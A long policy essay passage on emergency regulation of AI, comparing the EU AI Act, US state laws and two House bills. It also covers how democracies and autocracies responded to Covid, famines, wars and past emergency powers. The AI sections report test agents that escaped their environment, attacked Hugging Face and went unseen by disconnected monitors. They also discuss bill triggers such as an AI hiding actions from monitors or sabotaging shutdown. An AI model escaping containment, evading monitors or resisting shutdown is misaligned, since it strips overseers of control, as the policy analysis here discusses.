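The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states approved it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force that August. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. The Commission can now fine a developer or require it to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A model that a company uses only internally, like the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the Act.

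The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, while critics saw the delay as a concession to industry. The EU took about eight months to agree on the delay, compared with three years for the Act itself.

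American states have moved faster.

| Law | Proposed | Final approval | Applies to frontier developers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 72 hours |

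Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the bill aims to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models.

The one-year figure for California excludes a stricter bill by the same state senator, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 drew on an expert report he commissioned after the veto. Even one year is long compared with how fast AI improves. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and about 45-fold in the 22 months between the RAISE Act's introduction and its start date. The state laws partly address this by requiring developers to write and follow their own safety plans, which developers can update without a new statute.

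A short reporting deadline helps little if the law defines incidents too narrowly. California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it in California. The California and New York laws also give officials no power to order a model offline.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The text Lieu posted is date-stamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI established that the agents were its own, so the breach cannot explain most of what is in the bill. It may explain when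 the sponsors introduced it, and Anadolu Agency calls OpenAI's disclosure the immediate catalyst.

The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This revenue condition could exempt the newest models if it applies to each model separately. A model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, so the bill could not cover it until January, and its developer might have replaced it by then. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days and every year after that.

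Before it could issue an order, the department would have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
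- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly and sets no minimum harm, so a customer service agent that keeps offering refunds against its instructions could qualify. Companies would have to guess which cases to report, and officials would have to decide which ones deserved a response.

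In another way the power is too narrow, because an order has to wait for an incident. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards probably would not have counted as one, because the model had only done what people asked. Waiting is less of a problem when the incident is a system hiding its actions or resisting a shutdown, since that could happen before any serious harm.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The department could tell a company to block particular accounts, cut off every user or shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, so that a hospital relying on the system could keep working. Officials could not control the system directly, so the company would carry out the order and officials would check that it had.

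A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand. The company would have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Orders would have no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last until the department withdrew it or the court overturned it. The department would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

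The maximum fine is $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford even the higher fine for some time. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

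The bill might not have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the prototype. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to selected partners, but the bill would have covered it only if it also met the revenue condition.

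The government could counter that the break-in at Hugging Face wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had already left theirs. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, because the agents were pursuing the test's objective.

Excluding tests from reporting makes sense because developers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, to find it before customers do. If they had to report every case, officials would receive many false alarms and developers would have a reason to make their tests easier. Congress could keep the exclusion but limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

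The 15-day reporting rule would not have brought the news any sooner. The 15 days start when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on about 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day, though the rule would have given it until about 4 August. The rule would make more difference with a company that kept quiet for months. Had it applied to the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI would have missed the deadline only if it knew about the access before 26 August. Its report would also have gone to Washington, not to the Australian government.

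An order could have been useful even after the attack ended. The agents found another weakness in their test machines on 19 July, so stopping them the next day, once OpenAI had recognised them, might have prevented further damage.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the commerce secretary act before an incident. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill.

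| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that cost over $100 million in computing, are on offer to others and earned $500 million last year | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models used only inside the company |
| Ground for an order | An incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is an imminent risk |
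| Length of an order | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model provides weapons help that is not publicly available, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

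The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The secretary would normally first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to put the evidence in writing and issue a final order, which would end after 90 days unless a new finding justified renewing it.

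The developer could ask for a hearing, where the department would have to show that its evidence was adequate. But no court could review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose more than a month of business before a judge saw the evidence. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a single provisional order could have covered the whole period.

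In other ways, the bill would have constrained the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, tell Anthropic what would end the restriction, and send Congress a copy within three days. He might also have struggled to show a catastrophic risk, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export law if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign intelligence services.

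OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach by about 23 July, because the bill requires companies to report any loss of control and has no general exception for tests. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could dispute whether an incident counted. It is less certain that Lutnick could have suspended the agents. He would have had to find that they posed a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the attack had caused nothing close to that.

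### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its measures are mostly voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for regulation later.

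The accord came 17 days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for slower AI development. No legislature could have passed a law that quickly. But it gives officials no power to stop a model, and a company faces no legal penalty for breaking the accord. External auditors could still help if companies gave them full access. They might have noticed OpenAI's disconnected monitoring systems before the agents escaped. A company with something to hide would have the most reason to limit that access, which is why supporters of the FRONTIER Act want audits to be compulsory.

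### Why the bills have stalled

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, like the nuclear bills, will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post in the Democratic leadership in the next Congress, wants the House to pass it before the deadline. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

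House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The kill switch bill is in a third committee. A single AI committee could compare the two emergency powers and choose between them. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. Their opposition is understandable, since a new panel would also need time to hire staff and learn the subject.

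**Elections.** When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the House had one week left before a break that lasted until after the midterms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Mike Johnson, the speaker, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner on Congress: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The Hugging Face attack was evidently not serious enough to make Congress act.

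**State laws.** Congress has argued for more than a year over whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Trump then backed putting a ban into the annual defence bill, but senior lawmakers rejected the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. That December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

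The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several. Opponents reply that states have often acted while Congress stalled. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that an earlier draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling".

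The bill as introduced could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It does not delay the ban on state rules, but it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers a year to publish their safety plans. If the ban stopped California from enforcing its law, as the sponsors intend, developers could go months without having to report incidents or publish safety plans. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Trahan's November outline goes further and would override only weaker state laws. This would keep the fastest legislatures involved, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

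**Lobbying.** Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. After the industry objected to the act, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only once legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Groups that want stricter rules also lobby. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. She later changed her position, which suggests that such pressure can work, though the Democrats' election victory also gave her less reason to compromise.

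Even if a bill passed both houses, Trump could veto it. He has dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and said the claim that AI will destroy the world is a "hoax".

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating any new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

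The EU's experience shows the risk of acting early. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The EU was still negotiating the law when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for such models. A faster process might have produced a law that was out of date within months.

The FRONTIER Act could become outdated in a similar way. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If a model trained with half as many operations later became capable of a major cyberattack, the commerce secretary would have no power over it until Congress amended the law. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new law.

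Delay can also make an emergency power harder to use, because essential services may come to depend on AI before the power exists. In the earlier example of an escaped agent, cutting it off cost $2 million and was worthwhile at any probability above 0.4%. If banks and hospitals came to depend on the system and cutting it off cost $200 million, that threshold would rise to 40%, even if the danger were the same.

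Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The FRONTIER Act's time-limited orders follow this advice better than the kill switch bill's open-ended orders, but the Act's one-way threshold does not follow it.

Some campaigners want to slow AI development rather than speed up lawmaking. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, which its director says would give Congress time to write good legislation. But Congress would have to pass the halt first, and it would face the same obstacles as other AI legislation.

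Governments are also under pressure to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a directive to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow writes in *The 30-Day problem* that the directive responds to a real concern, because military purchasing can take years and would often deliver a model its developer had already replaced. She adds that existing law and congressional oversight still apply. To preserve such checks without slowing every decision, she suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make technical choices within them.

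But thirty days leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves. Anthropic's test breaches took at least 91 days to become public. If a similar problem emerged three months after a model's release, the Pentagon could already have relied on the model for two months, and switching it off might disrupt military operations.

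## Whether autocracies respond faster or better

An AI bill in Congress needs the approval of several committees, two chambers and a president. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to a new policy before it can take effect. If four veto players must agree in turn and each takes five days, a decision takes 20 days, whereas a ruler who decides alone takes five. Autocrats can also impose measures that courts or voters would stop in a democracy.

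China's early response to Covid-19 seemed to confirm that autocracies respond faster. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani 2022) describes a video of dozens of excavators clearing ground in Wuhan for a hospital that was due to open ten days after construction began. The government also confined tens of millions of people with almost no notice.

### When subordinates hide bad news

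The usual reply to the claim that autocracies respond faster is that autocrats find out about threats later. An official who reports an outbreak may get the blame for it, and if he keeps quiet, no free press or opposition can raise the alarm. For example, suppose a warning has to go through five people to reach the minister. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of passing it on from 80% to 60%, the chance that it reaches him falls from about 33% to about 8%.

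A democracy also has more routes for a warning to take, such as newspapers and local governments. If three independent routes each succeed a third of the time, at least one warning will arrive about 70% of the time. Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Institutional Origins of Protective COVID-19 Public Health Policy Responses* that this kind of duplication speeds up a response. They argue that duplicated authority does too, because a mayor or state governor can act while the national government hesitates.

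China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, on 23 January 2020, three days after the national government's experts confirmed that the new coronavirus spread between people. Most of the delay came before that confirmation. On 30 December an eye doctor in Wuhan, Li Wenliang, had warned former classmates about patients with an illness like SARS. The police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading rumours. The city announced 27 pneumonia cases on 31 December, but it reported no new ones for much of early January, while local and provincial political meetings were taking place.

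The decision therefore took three days, compared with ten in the UK after its scientists revised their estimate, but it came 24 days after Li's message. Any country would have spent some of that time studying a new virus. But *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%.

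The Chernobyl accident followed a similar course. A reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the plant's managers told Moscow that it was still intact and that radiation was low. The evacuation of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, began about 36 hours after the explosion. Once the order came, more than a thousand buses carried almost 50,000 people out in about three hours. The Soviet government told the public about the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. It had also kept a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad largely secret, which gave Chernobyl's operators little chance to learn from it.

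People hide bad news in democracies too. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the plant's owner took about two months to acknowledge that fuel had melted, and it later admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". Journalists and courts can expose a cover-up afterwards, but that may be too late to help the response.

### Who adopted Covid restrictions first

Two accidents and one outbreak are too few cases to show which effect is usually stronger. The pandemic allows a broader comparison because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months.

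*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It recorded how long each country took after its first reported case to adopt five measures, including school closures and bans on public events, and counted only measures that applied nationwide.

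Stronger democracies adopted measures more slowly. A country's daily rate of adoption was about 6% lower for each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 12%, so the true difference could be very small. Most of the delay was in closing schools and workplaces.

Stronger democracies were also more inclined to copy their neighbours. On average, each earlier adoption in a country's region raised its own daily rate of adoption by about 32%. The estimates imply almost no effect for a country scoring 60 on the democracy index, but an increase of about 50% for one scoring 90. The virus also reached neighbouring countries at around the same time, so some of the apparent copying may have been a common reaction to it. But the researchers found that a country's Covid death rate was a poor predictor of when it acted.

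Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic disagree about whether autocracies responded faster. Shvetsova and colleagues found that democracies responded faster and more strongly in the first months. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, which covers 188 countries, also found that democracies locked down sooner, and that leaders' personal traits made little difference. Piazza and Stronko, in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, found no difference in how strict the measures were, but found that authoritarian governments reached their strictest measures sooner.

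The samples explain part of the conflict between these findings. The OECD has almost no autocracies, so Sebhatu and colleagues mostly compared strong democracies with weaker ones, such as Hungary. Their result could hold within that group even if democracies as a whole were faster than China, Russia and other states outside it.

Shvetsova and colleagues counted measures by governments at different levels. In a federal country, most people may already be living under state or regional restrictions before any national rule exists, so the country looks slow if researchers count only national measures.

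The method measures response time from a country's first recorded case, which comes earlier in countries that test widely. A government that misses or hides its first cases therefore looks faster than it was. For the same reason, the method cannot capture delays like the one in Wuhan.

A "fast" response can mean acting early or reaching the strictest measure early. Suppose one government bans large events on day 5 and orders a lockdown on day 30, while another does nothing until day 20 and then locks down. The first government acts earlier but takes longer to reach its strictest measure. Piazza and Stronko's result is therefore compatible with democracies having started earlier.

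A longer study suggests that copying also affected how restrictions ended. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) uses daily data on how strict OECD countries' rules were from January 2020 to March 2022. When neighbours tightened restrictions, countries tended to follow within days, but they did not follow when neighbours relaxed them. As a result, some governments may have kept restrictions longer than they should have.

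The copying was stronger in countries with lower institutional quality. This could still be consistent with the finding that strong democracies copied more, because institutional quality and electoral democracy are different things, and the first study ended after eleven weeks. Strong democracies may have relied on their neighbours in March 2020, when nobody knew much, and less as their own evidence improved.

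### Covid deaths and missing deaths

Acting quickly is useful only if it reduces harm. Official statistics suggested that autocracies had fewer Covid deaths than democracies. Cassan and Van Steenvoort describe two possible explanations: autocracies contained the virus better ("efficient autocracy"), or they reported a smaller share of their deaths ("biasing autocracy").

Excess mortality can help to distinguish countries that had few Covid deaths from those that underreported them. It is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, so a government can't lower it by recording Covid deaths as pneumonia. Knutsen and Kolvani compared official Covid deaths up to September 2021 with The Economist's estimates of excess deaths. They split countries at the midpoint of a democracy index from V-Dem, a research project that surveys experts on political systems.

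| Deaths per 100,000 people | More democratic countries | More autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official Covid deaths | 116 | 39 |
| Excess deaths missing from the official count | 51 | 152 |
| Implied total | 167 | 191 |

The autocracies officially had a third as many deaths as the democracies, but the implied totals put them slightly behind. After controlling for income, age and other differences between countries, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear overall link between democracy and excess deaths.

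State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, mattered more. Moving from the least to the most impartial and rule-following administration was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. Democracy was associated with fewer deaths where the administration was at least about as good as Mexico's or Poland's, and possibly with more deaths where it was very weak. Elected leaders may have stronger reasons to save lives, but they need capable officials to do it.

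The Economist's estimates are weakest where governments publish no reliable death records. For those countries, The Economist used a statistical model with 121 indicators, including some of V-Dem's measures of democracy. Part of any relationship between democracy and deaths in these estimates could therefore come from the model.

*Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) instead used World Health Organization estimates of excess deaths. In the 93 countries that reported total deaths, democracies had more official Covid deaths but fewer excess deaths, though the evidence on excess deaths was weak. It was weaker still when countries with modelled figures were added, bringing the total to 158.

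The evidence of under-counting was stronger. Each month, the most autocratic countries left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people out of their official figures than the most democratic ones did. In a country of 50 million, that is about 6,350 deaths a month. The researchers controlled for income and government effectiveness, so neither is likely to explain the whole gap. They cannot prove that any particular government hid deaths on purpose, because a country that tests few people will also miss many Covid deaths, but they consider the case against Belarus clear.

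Neumayer and Plümper also controlled for reported infections, which makes their result on excess deaths harder to interpret. If an autocracy kept deaths down by preventing infections, this control would remove much of that success from the comparison. The control would also be unreliable if the government under-reported infections.

McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Institutions and Practices, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, add that the results of early studies often reflected where the virus had arrived first. Using later data on countries with at least a million people, they found that democracies had neither higher reported death rates nor lower vaccination rates. Wealth and public health capacity helped explain which countries vaccinated more people.

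All these data end before December 2022, when China abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks and with poor preparation. Many older people had not had a booster, and independent estimates put the deaths that followed at over a million, far above the official figure. China had kept deaths very low until then by severely restricting personal freedom, so its record looks much better if the count stops in 2021.

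### Natural disasters, famines and wars

Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) covers 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had no fewer disasters than poorer ones but had fewer deaths from them. Democracies also had fewer deaths, even after Kahn accounted for income, so wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. State capacity is harder to rule out as an explanation, because countries with better institutions in general also had fewer deaths.

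China kept the death toll of the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, about 242,000, secret for three years. If autocracies also hid deaths during the period Kahn studied, the real difference between them and democracies would be larger than the one he found, so concealment probably does not explain his result.

*Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2011) points to building rules that governments enforce before an earthquake, so the lower death tolls need not come from a faster response. The paper found that older democracies reacted more to a high earthquake risk than younger ones, and that autocracies with well-established ruling parties reacted more than other autocracies. Whether leaders expect to benefit from protecting the public may therefore matter more than whether they hold elections.

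**Famine.** In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores it expects to lose office. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, so the government thought it had far more grain than it did, and no opposition could challenge its policy.

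Wealth cannot explain the difference in Sen's comparison, since India was very poor when it avoided major famines after independence. State capacity might explain some of it, because India had inherited detailed famine-relief procedures from British rule. Critics also dispute Sen's claim that functioning democracies avoid major famines, citing deaths in Bihar in 1966–67 and in Niger in 2005. Whether these cases contradict the claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy.

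India was much less successful against ordinary hunger. Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that because India's everyday death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. Voters and newspapers reacted to a sudden famine but put less pressure on governments over deaths that happened every year, much as American voters rewarded relief but largely ignored prevention.

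Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships. They argue that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, because they could lose office if defeated and because open debate exposes weak plans. They also argue that soldiers from democracies fight better. Their analysis controls for military and industrial strength, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain the result, though better-organised states may also supply and train their armies better.

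Alexander Downes disputed Reiter and Stam's finding that democracies are more likely to win wars in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and had treated countries that joined a war later as targets. When Downes included draws and counted late joiners separately, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also pointed to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated in Vietnam in 1965 despite serious doubts about victory, partly to protect his domestic programme. Reiter and Stam defended their coding, but a result that depends on how researchers classify draws and late joiners is weak support for a general democratic advantage.

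### China's plans for AI emergencies

China has gone further than most countries in writing AI into its emergency plans. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how it would apply its general Emergency Response Law to AI. The law divides an emergency into four phases:

- Prevention and preparedness, which includes writing response plans.
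- Monitoring and early warning.
- Response and rescue, such as restricting a dangerous model.
- Recovery and reconstruction, when officials investigate what went wrong and revise their plans.

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. That April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The UK, by contrast, reportedly classes AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency.

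In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed but non-binding guidelines. They sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The security tests that developers must pass before release mostly concern content, discrimination and similar harms. A February 2024 draft of China's basic security requirements asked developers to watch for AI that could copy itself or help make biological weapons, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend making tests for catastrophic risks compulsory, and call China's preparedness mechanisms "underdeveloped".

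Zhang and colleagues don't describe any drills of the AI plans or any serious AI emergency in which the plans were used. They list regular exercises among the measures China could adopt. The government may have held unpublicised exercises, but those would give outsiders no evidence of how well the plans work.

The closest thing to a test came in early 2026, when Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February a government vulnerability database carried a warning that the agent could take unauthorised actions. In March the national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent might delete emails or important business data after misunderstanding an instruction. Regulators moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

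This response took weeks from the first of these warnings, though Zhang and colleagues call it swift. The US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn about a day after hearing of a weakness. The cases are not equivalent, because Washington had one company to contact, while anyone could download and run OpenClaw. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that China is faster at restricting AI. The OpenClaw case also shows only how Chinese officials issue warnings and take precautions, since they did not have to contain an agent that was already causing widespread damage.

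A written plan also doesn't ensure that bad news reaches the government. After SARS, China built an advanced network that let doctors report infectious diseases to the central government, and the emergency law in force in 2019 forbade officials to delay or conceal reports. Neither stopped the authorities from silencing doctors in Wuhan. An engineer whose AI agent escaped from a test might face similar pressure to stay quiet, especially if their employer were important to the government's plans.

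These comparisons show no consistent evidence that autocracies act sooner, but fairly strong evidence that they hide more deaths in their official figures. The evidence on outcomes is mixed, and state capacity often explains as much of the difference as the type of government does. The studies cover dangers that lasted from hours to years, and none that lasted only minutes. In a missile attack, having fewer people who can block a decision would give an autocrat no advantage over the US president, who can already order a launch alone.

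## Emergency powers and how to limit them

Democracies can also let one person decide quickly. Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency powers, which an executive may use only in a declared or defined emergency. Taking these powers back is harder, because the person who holds them usually has the most say in whether the emergency has ended.

How well an emergency power is limited depends heavily on what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under a sunset clause, a power ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the power instead lasts until the legislature votes to end it, a divided legislature leaves it in place.

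### Rome and Weimar

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic met emergencies by appointing a dictator. The Senate asked for one, and a consul appointed him. The dictator had a specific task, such as fighting a war, and left office when he finished it or after six months at most. According to tradition, the dictator Cincinnatus rescued a trapped Roman army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks.

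The Romans stopped appointing dictators in wartime after the war with Hannibal, when they began to fight overseas wars that were too long for a dictator's six-month term. Sulla revived the office without a time limit in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The old limits had worked while no dictator had an army willing to fight Rome for him.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 let the president both declare an emergency and use the emergency powers. Under Article 48, he could take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order and suspend seven basic rights. He had to tell parliament (the Reichstag) immediately and revoke the measures if a majority demanded it, but another article let him dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted by 236 to 222 to revoke a budget decree, so President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued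 a new version of the decree. In 1932 he issued about 60 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

Article 48 had also helped the republic survive its first years, when President Ebert used it against armed uprisings. By the summer of 1932 the Nazis and Communists held more than half the seats, so the Reichstag could revoke a decree but could not agree on a government. On 28 February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties "until further notice". The Nazis used the decree to arrest their opponents, and it stayed in force until 1945.

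### Whether courts and legislatures should defer

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency. The executive has the intelligence reports and can act within hours. Judges hear a case much later and know less, and legislators first have to agree among themselves. Posner and Vermeule accept that executives make mistakes but doubt that judges can block bad measures during an emergency without also blocking good ones.

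*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is a hard case for Posner and Vermeule, who argue that courts should defer to the executive in emergencies. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, largely because the military said it was necessary. Government lawyers had withheld a naval intelligence report that contradicted the military's claims. The judges were badly informed, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, but a court that defers gives the government little reason to inform it better. The removals also began months after Pearl Harbor, so there had been time to look at the evidence.

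Stephen Holmes argued in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that emergency-room staff have far less time than most presidents, yet they follow strict protocols. They check a patient's blood type before a transfusion because people in a hurry make mistakes, and the wrong type can kill the patient. On his view, a government that drops its rules to save time loses a protection against the errors it is most likely to make.

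There is some experimental evidence for writing emergency rules beforehand. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had a checklist and 23% when they did not. But doctors already knew the right steps for those crises, and nobody had such a list for a new coronavirus. Surgeons also don't need a court's permission during an operation, so the trial's results are compatible with keeping courts out of the first few hours of an emergency.

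Holmes's argument fits alarms that recur, such as missile warnings or break-ins to computer networks, because people can learn which errors to expect. Even then, the rule has to be good, and critics say the US launch checklist is not. Posner and Vermeule's argument fits a new danger that leaves only hours or days to respond, such as an AI agent behaving in an unprecedented way. It is much weaker for an epidemic or a war that lasts for months, because judges and legislators have time to catch up.

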